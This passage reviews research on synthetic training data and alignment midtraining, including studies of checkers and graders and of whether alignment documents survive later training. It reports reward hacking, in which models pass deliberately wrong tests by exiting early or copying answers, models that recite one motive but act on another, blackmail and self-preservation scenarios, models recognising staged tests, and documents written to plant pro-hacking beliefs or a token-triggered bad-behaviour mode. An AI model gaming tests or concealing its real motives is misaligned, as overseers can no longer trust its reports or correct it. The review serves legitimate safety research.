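A developer can also discard bad outputs before training. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) work out how good the checker must be in a simple classification problem with unlimited data. Let φ be the chance that the checker keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

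> break-even error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

At the break-even error rate, correct and wrong examples are equally common among those kept. For a mediocre checker that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones, this rate is 75%, so the generator could be wrong most of the time.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a model that computes eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. When the model listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was within 1% of the truth in 60% of cases, but the model often failed to rank a good answer first, and its top choice was that close in only 19% of cases. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers was less accurate than the model that generated them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

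A more capable model isn't necessarily a better checker. A second experiment compared three ways of selecting the best news summaries written by Llama 2. With the summaries closest to the human-written ones, training on an eighth of the synthetic data beat training on the full human dataset. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better than chance at selecting them. However, its selections were the summaries most predictable to the model, which is a cruder test than judging each one against written criteria.

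Stricter selection can also do harm. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a checker that measures every error exactly. As the checker's threshold tightens, fewer examples pass, and most of those can be cases the generator already handled well. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, the final error can fall at first and then rise again.

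Over many rounds, the checker affects the result more than the generator does. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for a linear model, repeated generation, selection and retraining converges on whatever the checker treats as correct. If the checker is slightly biased, the model improves for a while and then levels off or gets worse.

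Their image experiment shows that the improvement comes from the checker. A generator trained on 500 handwritten digits was retrained 40 times, each time on the tenth of its output that a checker rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the best checker had also been trained on those 60,000 images, and its selections passed some of what it had learned to the generator. With weaker checkers, image quality stopped improving early or got worse.

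### Synthetic pretraining at scale

Most large experiments cover a single round of training on model output, which is closer to current practice than a hundred rounds. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models and compared web text with two kinds of synthetic text: rephrased web pages, and new textbook chapters generated from only keywords or an outline.

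Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone in the larger runs. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse with textbooks but not with rephrased text.

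*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuning on mathematics, not pretraining. Open models wrote questions based on web documents and answered them, and nobody checked the answers. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4.5 billion tokens of this data solved 71% of a standard set of competition problems. The paper's best-known figure, that gains diminish beyond about 300 billion tokens, is a projection to 67 times as many tokens as the largest real run used.

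The best synthetic share also depends on what the synthetic text replaces. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their models only 50 billion tokens of real text for a trillion-token run, so the alternative to synthetic text was to repeat the real text 20 times. The shares that worked best in these runs, reported in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), rose with model size. By contrast, Kang and colleagues had plenty of fresh web text, and their larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

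The table also includes two studies of training on a small set of source documents: *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026).

| Study | Parameters of the trained model | Training tokens | Synthetic share | Where gains flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | up to 200 billion | best at about 30% rephrased, or often under 5% textbooks in small runs | generator of 8 billion parameters |
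| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | 1 trillion | best at 12.5% | 125 billion synthetic tokens |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | 1 trillion | best at 25%, the highest tried | not found |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 500 million to 6.2 billion | 21 billion | 50%, fixed | generator of 1 billion parameters |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million real tokens, repeated | tuned for each run | 32 rewrites per document |
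| *Synthetic Mixed Training* | 8 billion | up to 700 million synthetic | about 90%, fixed | within 700 million tokens |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 4.5 billion, fine-tuning | 100% | 300 billion tokens, projected |

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes an even larger commercial run, in which the largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 20 trillion. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for the project went into that pool, they made up about 40% of it.

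In these studies, larger generators added little. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better than text from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse at rewriting pages in clean prose. Niklaus and colleagues' 6.2-billion-parameter model scored 16.9 when trained with text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 with text from a 27-billion one. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, increasing the generator from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved question-and-answer data by 0.1%.

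The method of rewriting matters more. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a more varied set of rewriting styles beat the strongest earlier synthetic dataset by two to three points for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of ordinary rewrites levelled off at the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all versions of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80.

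### What carries over to alignment data

The best shares of synthetic text in these studies don't carry over to alignment training, because they are the ones that best teach a model to predict text or answer factual questions. A developer adding alignment documents wants to change how the model behaves while losing as little of that ability as possible. Small amounts of invented text seem fairly harmless in these studies, which makes it less likely that the 1% of synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' models explains the whole four-point drop in general ability.

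Returns probably flatten for alignment data too, in some form. Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 documents written for each side of each test question, far beyond the 32 versions at which Kim and colleagues' rewrites stopped helping. The comparison is loose, since new stories about a dilemma vary more than new versions of a web page. Qin and colleagues postponed the plateau by using questions that recombined concepts. With 2,000 source documents, these questions kept improving the model up to 150 questions per document, after rephrased questions had stopped helping. The equivalent for alignment would be to combine principles, for example in a story where protecting privacy conflicts with deferring to operators.

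The results on generator size are the easiest to misapply. A small model can rephrase a web page well because the page supplies the content. A small model may also be enough to write a story about an AI if the prompt already states what the AI does and why, but these studies offer no evidence that a small model can work out for itself what good conduct would be. Even in rephrasing, Niklaus and colleagues found that a prompt requiring the model to plan first worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a 1-billion-parameter one.

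### Conduct has no answer key

Alignment differs most from mathematics and programming in how outputs can be checked. Software can compare a number with the right answer or run a program against tests. Deciding whether an AI should have reported its suspicions to the finance director takes judgement, and with millions of documents, a model has to do the judging. That model has usually learned from much the same web text as the generator, and is often the generator itself.

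Feng and colleagues' formula shows how much damage an error shared by the generator and the grader could do. If the grader keeps 95% of good documents and 5% of bad ones, the break-even error rate is 95%. Suppose that 1% of the documents concern an AI that could bypass a restriction for a good cause, and that the generator and grader both wrongly approve of bypassing it. The generator gets 90% of these documents wrong, and the grader keeps 95% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The break-even rate for this subject is then 5%, and selection raises the share of wrong documents from 90% to 99.4%. The grader's overall accuracy falls only from 95% to about 94%, so the problem would barely show in a general test.

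Repeating the process makes this worse. Yi and colleagues' result implies that a developer who keeps using one grader ends up with a model that follows the constitution as that grader applies it. If each new model becomes the next grader, the standard can drift, and their theorem no longer gives a fixed end point.

Software can check some conduct without a judge. In a simulated task with tools, it can compare the AI's final report with the log of its actions and catch a claim to have run a test that it never ran. For other conduct, people have to provide the independent check. For $5,000, specialists could label 1,000 documents, chosen by subject instead of at random, to estimate φ and ψ before any training. A grader from another company may also help, although the Llama 3 result is a reason not to assume so.

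### Whether a student can exceed its generator

Yang and colleagues repeat the common claim that a model trained on a teacher's text improves quickly but only up to the teacher's level. The eigenvalue experiment without a checker fits this claim, since 50 times as much data as the generator had seen still produced a worse model. The claim doesn't hold once the process adds something to the generator's ordinary output.

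Selection can add new information, as the same experiment showed with a perfect checker, and so can a source document. Yang and colleagues avoided using a stronger teacher by training their generator on pairs of related texts from the same corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. The generator then wrote new documents based on existing ones. Models trained on a mixture of the real and synthetic documents gained 42% to 58% of what they would have gained from roughly ten to twenty times as much real text.

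The clearest counterexample for conduct comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved far less in the honeypots after training on the difficult-advice conversations, which it had written itself. With temporary instructions and rewriting against the constitution, it produced better replies than it normally gave, and training taught it to reply that way by default.

The limit therefore depends on the generator, its instructions, its sources and the checker together. A weak generator can produce a better student if it sometimes writes a good answer and the checker can identify it. Using a more capable generator doesn't remove the limit if the checker makes the same mistakes.

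## Tests of whether the gains survive further training and reach real use

Researchers measured most of the improvements described so far soon after training the model on the synthetic text, or after a fairly short round of chat training. A commercial model goes through much more training before release, and much of it rewards correct mathematics, working code and finished tasks instead of good conduct. Several teams have tested how much of the benefit remains after further training, with conflicting results.

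### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

The test closest to a commercial training run comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the good option, and the second on the same number of documents in which the AI chooses the bad option. The third skipped this stage.

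All three then went through the same reasoning training, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers software can check. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

On the two-option questions, the model trained on the good documents chose the good option most often and the model trained on the bad ones least often, as expected. All three models chose it much more often than in the original experiment, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which the documents did not cover.

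The team then ran seven chat tests. In one, the model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that tend to draw deceptive answers from a model. This test is closer to real use than any in the other studies below. On five of the seven tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. On the other two, the models trained on good documents behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while those trained on bad documents gave better answers on difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law.

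The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they had tools and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on good documents did best on two of these tests, including one about falsifying logs, and worst on another.

On every chat test, the models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures, whether or not the AI in them gives in, makes the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. But the third model was given no other text in place of the 340 million tokens, so the benefit could also come from some other effect of the extra training. A fourth model trained on the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have shown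 how much of the benefit depends on the subject.

On tests other than the two-option questions, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. Scores improved on every chat test except blackmail, even though this training rewarded only correct answers. The team calls its results preliminary. It tried only one kind of document and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

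### The Charter and Coin task

OpenAI's experiment shows that the effect faded but doesn't isolate the cause. Baines and colleagues designed a simpler task so that they could change one part of the later training at a time. An AI clerk in an invented trading port assigns voyages to crews. Some of the researchers' synthetic documents describe clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill for the voyage, hold any specialty it requires and have made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules settle ties. Other documents describe clerks who choose whichever crew is cheapest. The researchers call the two motives Charter and Coin.

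In one published example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Of the five crews available, only one, called Kest, has a skill of 4 or more, so the charter requires the clerk to choose Kest. Kest charges 40 coins to start, 20 a day for each sailor and 65 for its specialty:

> 40 + (3 × 5 × 20) + 65 = 405 coins

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510. This example is ambiguous because a clerk who followed the charter and a clerk who wanted the most profit would both choose Kest. If Kest charged 30 coins a day for each sailor, its price would rise to 555. The first clerk would still choose Kest, but the second would choose Uvara.

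The largest model in the study was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 190 million tokens of documents (47.5 million tokens repeated four times) and an equal amount of ordinary text. They then gave it general chat training, followed by 8,192 examples of the task, and tested it on cases where the two motives lead to different choices of crew. The table shows how often it chose the charter's crew in those cases.

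| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When every example was ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. But replacing only 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, nearly erased the effect of the Charter documents. The Coin documents held up better against 164 contrary examples, perhaps because models lean towards the cheapest crew anyway. (The 0% figure is unreliable, since that model gave unreadable answers 38% of the time.)

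The 164 examples are more powerful than their number suggests. The other 8,028 tell the model nothing about which motive to follow, so everything the fine-tuning reveals on that point favours Coin. Suppose a model begins with odds of a million to one that the clerk follows the charter. Suppose also that such a clerk would choose the cheaper crew by mistake in 5% of conflicting cases, and a profit-seeking clerk would choose it in 95%. By Bayes' rule, each Coin example divides the odds by 19:

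> 1,000,000 ÷ 19⁵ ≈ 0.4

After five examples, profit is already the more likely motive. Language models don't update exactly like this, but the calculation suggests why adding more documents might be a poor defence. In the experiment, increasing the documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised the share of Charter choices after the conflicting examples only from 13% to 17%.

### Conflicting examples among good demonstrations

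The Charter task may exaggerate the danger, because real post-training data contains many examples that clearly support the developer's intentions. For a fairer comparison, Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' self-preservation experiment in an appendix. Nearly all the demonstrations in that experiment show good conduct and give reasons for it. Baines and colleagues replaced some of them with responses that violate the model spec, then measured how often Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in the email test.

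| Demonstrations that violate the spec | With documents | Without documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% | 38 points |
| 2% | 31% | 65% | 34 points |

The bad demonstrations did a lot of harm to the model trained on the documents, but nearly as much to the model trained without them, so the documents still added 34 points. In the Charter task, the same share of conflicting examples cut the documents' benefit from 53 points to 8. The results likely differ because the remaining demonstrations support what the documents teach in one experiment and are neutral in the other.

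This protection has limits. When a fifth of the demonstrations violated the spec, even the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as before any of this training. Supporting examples don't always preserve the documents' benefit. In another version of the Charter task, most of it disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured Charter, 10% favoured Coin and the rest were ambiguous.

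The team also repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with both the affordability and the pro-American documents. They asked whether documents and chats together changed the model's values by more than the sum of their separate effects:

> extra effect = (both − chats only) − (documents only − neither)

The effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and marginally positive in a seventh, so the original finding seems real but far from dependable. With the Llama model, for instance, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability.

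### Rules that no demonstration covers

One hope is that synthetic documents will teach the many principles for which a developer has no examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues wrote documents describing all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew. This time every example followed the charter, but the examples depended on only five of the rules, leaving out the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers.

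The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. In cases that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. This is real progress, but even GLM-4.5-Air still broke these rules about half the time, too often to have learned them in any useful sense.

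Much of the benefit came from documents that work through a case, such as a memo that compares four crews and explains which one should have won. Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew 22% of the time without documents and 65% with the normal mixture. When the researchers replaced every worked case with general description, keeping the number of tokens the same, it chose that crew 37% of the time. Developers who want documents about a principle should therefore probably include many scenes in which an AI applies it.

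Demonstrations can even weaken a rule they leave out. The team invented a programming language called Python 4, with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The documents described all the rules, while the coding examples used four of them and avoided four others. Before training on any examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the four avoided rules in 75% of the problems that called for them. After training on about 1,000 examples, it used them in 50%. The smallest model's rate fell from 48% to 9%. The examples never contradicted these rules, but the models seem to have learned to write code like the examples, which didn't use them.

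If conduct works the same way, a large set of demonstrations about honesty could weaken what a model learned about privacy from the documents. Writing at least a few demonstrations for each principle in a constitution would probably be worth the modest cost.

### Models that state a motive and act on another

After training on the 164 conflicting examples, the Charter model favoured profit in its actual assignments, but its answers to ordinary questions barely changed. It could still state the charter's rules, recited them when asked how it would choose a crew, and chose following rules over making money about as often as before. A developer who only interviewed the model about its values would have concluded that the documents had worked.

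Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. Baines and colleagues took the changes that the documents had made to a 26-billion-parameter base model and added them to a finished chat model. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter model followed the charter more often than a control model did, by 34 percentage points in the main text and 20 in the full results. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without written reasoning, reduced the difference to 8 points, and both models then usually chose the cheapest crew.

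When the models could reason before answering, the documents had a moderate effect, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. The Charter model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. It may have forgotten some of the rules. Or reinforcement learning may favour the easiest way to earn the reward, and adding up prices is easier than checking seven rules. If so, an unwanted motive that is also a convenient shortcut might be especially hard to prevent with documents.

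*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) covers a more worrying case of a model that says one thing and does another. It studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a reward without doing the task. A model that learns to do this can become broadly misaligned, which is another form of the emergent misalignment described earlier. Inoculation prompting, which here means telling the model that hacking is acceptable, can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny examined whether documents could provide the same protection in advance.

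Researchers generated 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents using a LoRA adapter. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and judged its own hacked solutions more leniently. The researchers next trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Honest solutions failed these tests, but the model could pass by ending the program before the test ran or by copying in the expected answers.

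Training on the documents made the outcome worse. On an average of ten misconduct measures, the four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack, while five models not trained on them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine results into groups of four and five puts the four highest together, so chance would produce this result less than 1% of the time. Inoculation prompting did protect models in the same setting.

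On one of the ten measures, a staged scenario about a new monitoring system, the documents raised the rate of misconduct from almost nothing to about 90% before the model had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny can't fully explain this. Across the other nine measures, the documents hardly changed the model's score at first, but learning to hack then raised it by 0.134, compared with 0.033 for the model that had not read them.

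They think the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned in pretraining. Teaching a new link was easier. In a second experiment, they trained a model on 59 million tokens of documents saying that models that hack also judge actions by their outcomes. After the model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it gave outcome-based reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

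The quality of the documents may also have contributed. One published sample, written as a *Scientific American* article, spends several paragraphs on reward hacking as a warning sign before explaining why experts changed their minds. It closely resembles the conversion stories that Google DeepMind found muddled the lesson. Documents like this repeatedly mention hacking and danger together, which could strengthen the link they are meant to break. The researchers suspect that the link grew stronger, but they haven't tested whether differently written documents would avoid the problem.

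### A mode reserved for bad behaviour

A related experiment had more success with a new association. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added an invented token to a model's vocabulary as the name of a special mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode, for the sake of safety research, and behave well the rest of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing harmful advice, with a system prompt that stated the mode was on.

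Outside the mode, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents. Its average rate of misconduct on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. The first model still picked up harmless features of the conversations, such as a habit of answering in German, so the fine-tuning did affect it.

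These results fit the idea that teaching new associations is easier than breaking old ones. The comparison with *Shallow Beliefs* is loose, though, because O'Brien and colleagues trained all the weights of a base model, while Jose and Stastny trained an add-on to a finished assistant. The method also did not work reliably for models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts resembling those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back without the special token. Inoculation prompting, which uses no documents, worked better.

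### Anthropic's evidence that the gains last

Anthropic's results are the main evidence on the other side. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Claude Haiku-class model. One had only general supervised fine-tuning. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, and then each received either general fine-tuning, training on conversations about avoiding harm, or training on conversations about the model's own values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning in settings that reward harmless behaviour.

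The versions trained on documents did better in the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and in a broad automated assessment. They kept their lead throughout the reinforcement learning, although the version without documents also improved. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthen each other.

This is good evidence that harmlessness training doesn't wipe out the effect of the documents, but weaker evidence about the rest of a commercial training run. The team chose these settings because they were the most likely to reduce misconduct, so the later training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Long training on code and mathematics, as in OpenAI's test, could have a different effect. The team also says it doesn't expect its methods to stop a model from learning to hack when the training rewards hacking, so the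 results of Jose and Stastny don't contradict its claims.

### What production models can show

Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with these methods, misbehaved in none of the honeypot tests, a large improvement on the Claude 4 models. It had been through all of the company's training, so the result shows that the documents are compatible with a well-behaved commercial model. It is much harder to tell how much the documents contributed to the improvement.

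Anthropic changed many other things between the two generations. It added the advice conversations, revised the rewards, altered the reinforcement learning settings and made what it calls more prosaic improvements to its data. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmlessness training, and the model's honeypot scores improved slightly but significantly faster. Any of these changes could have helped Opus 4.5. To measure the documents' contribution, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of the model with everything except the documents, which would be very expensive at that size.

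Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are even less useful as evidence because Anthropic trained them on near-copies of the honeypots, which it did not do with any other production model, including Opus 4.5.

Another problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, but later models' pretraining data may include web text about that scenario and similar tests. OpenAI also raises the possibility that training on alignment documents makes models better at recognising tests. A model trained on thousands of stories about AIs tempted to escape shutdown could easily recognise a staged version. Its score would then improve even if its behaviour in real use did not.

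Developers could check for this by comparing models trained with and without the documents, both on obviously staged tests and on tests drawn from ordinary use, like OpenAI's replayed conversations. If the advantage appears only in the staged tests, recognition is the more likely explanation. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

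### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the studies. "Against" introduces the result for a comparable model that had not read the documents.

| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens, AIs in dilemmas | 6.9 billion parameters | Chats, then preference pairs | Two-option questions | 13% misaligned, against 35% |
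| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens, reasons behind a spec | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Good demonstrations | Company email | 5% misaligned, against 48% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution | Haiku class | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Honeypots and broader assessment | Advantage lasted |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens, AIs in dilemmas | Size of o4-mini | Reasoning training, no safety training | Questions, chats and tasks with tools | Advantage on questions, none on average with tools |
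| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens, Charter | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 8,192 examples, 164 of them conflicting | Choice of crew | 13% Charter, against 5% |
| Jose and Stastny | 200 million tokens, hacking is acceptable | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Reinforcement learning that rewards hacking | Ten measures of misconduct | More misaligned |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million tokens, a mode for bad behaviour | Nemotron 3, 120 billion | Harmful advice given in that mode | Broader tests outside the mode | 17% misaligned, against 41% |

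The amount of text explains little of the disagreement. OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic's largest reported corpora contain, and Li's team got a large effect with about an eighth as many. Model size doesn't explain much either. In the Charter task, the documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, but they worked on all the larger models when the examples were ambiguous. Conflicting examples overrode the documents at every size.

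The best-supported explanation for whether the gains last is what the later training taught. The documents helped most where the next stage rewarded or demonstrated the same values. Their effect faded where the next stage had nothing to do with conduct, and they mostly failed where it taught the opposite. The Charter experiments are the strongest evidence, because the researchers kept the model and the documents the same and changed only 2% of the examples. The special mode is a partial exception, since its documents told the model in advance how to interpret the bad examples.

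The content of the documents probably also matters. OpenAI used short accounts of an AI choosing between two options, while Anthropic's corpus describes a whole character and gives reasons that could apply to an unfamiliar task. OpenAI's team would like to try documents about a model's spec, among other alternatives.

The results may also differ partly because the companies chose different tests. Blackmail is the only kind of scenario both companies used, and OpenAI's aligned documents helped there, even after reasoning training. OpenAI might have reported a success if it had tested only honeypots, and Anthropic might have found weaker effects in tests of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

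Four training runs could distinguish between the two leading explanations. A developer would train two copies of a base model on OpenAI's documents and two on Anthropic's. One copy from each pair would then get reasoning training and the other harmlessness training, and the developer would run the same tests on all four. A new corpus of 340 million tokens would cost about $27,000 using Dearnaley's recipe with Claude Fable 5.2, or $340 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The reinforcement learning would cost far more, but a leading company already has everything it would need to run the experiment.
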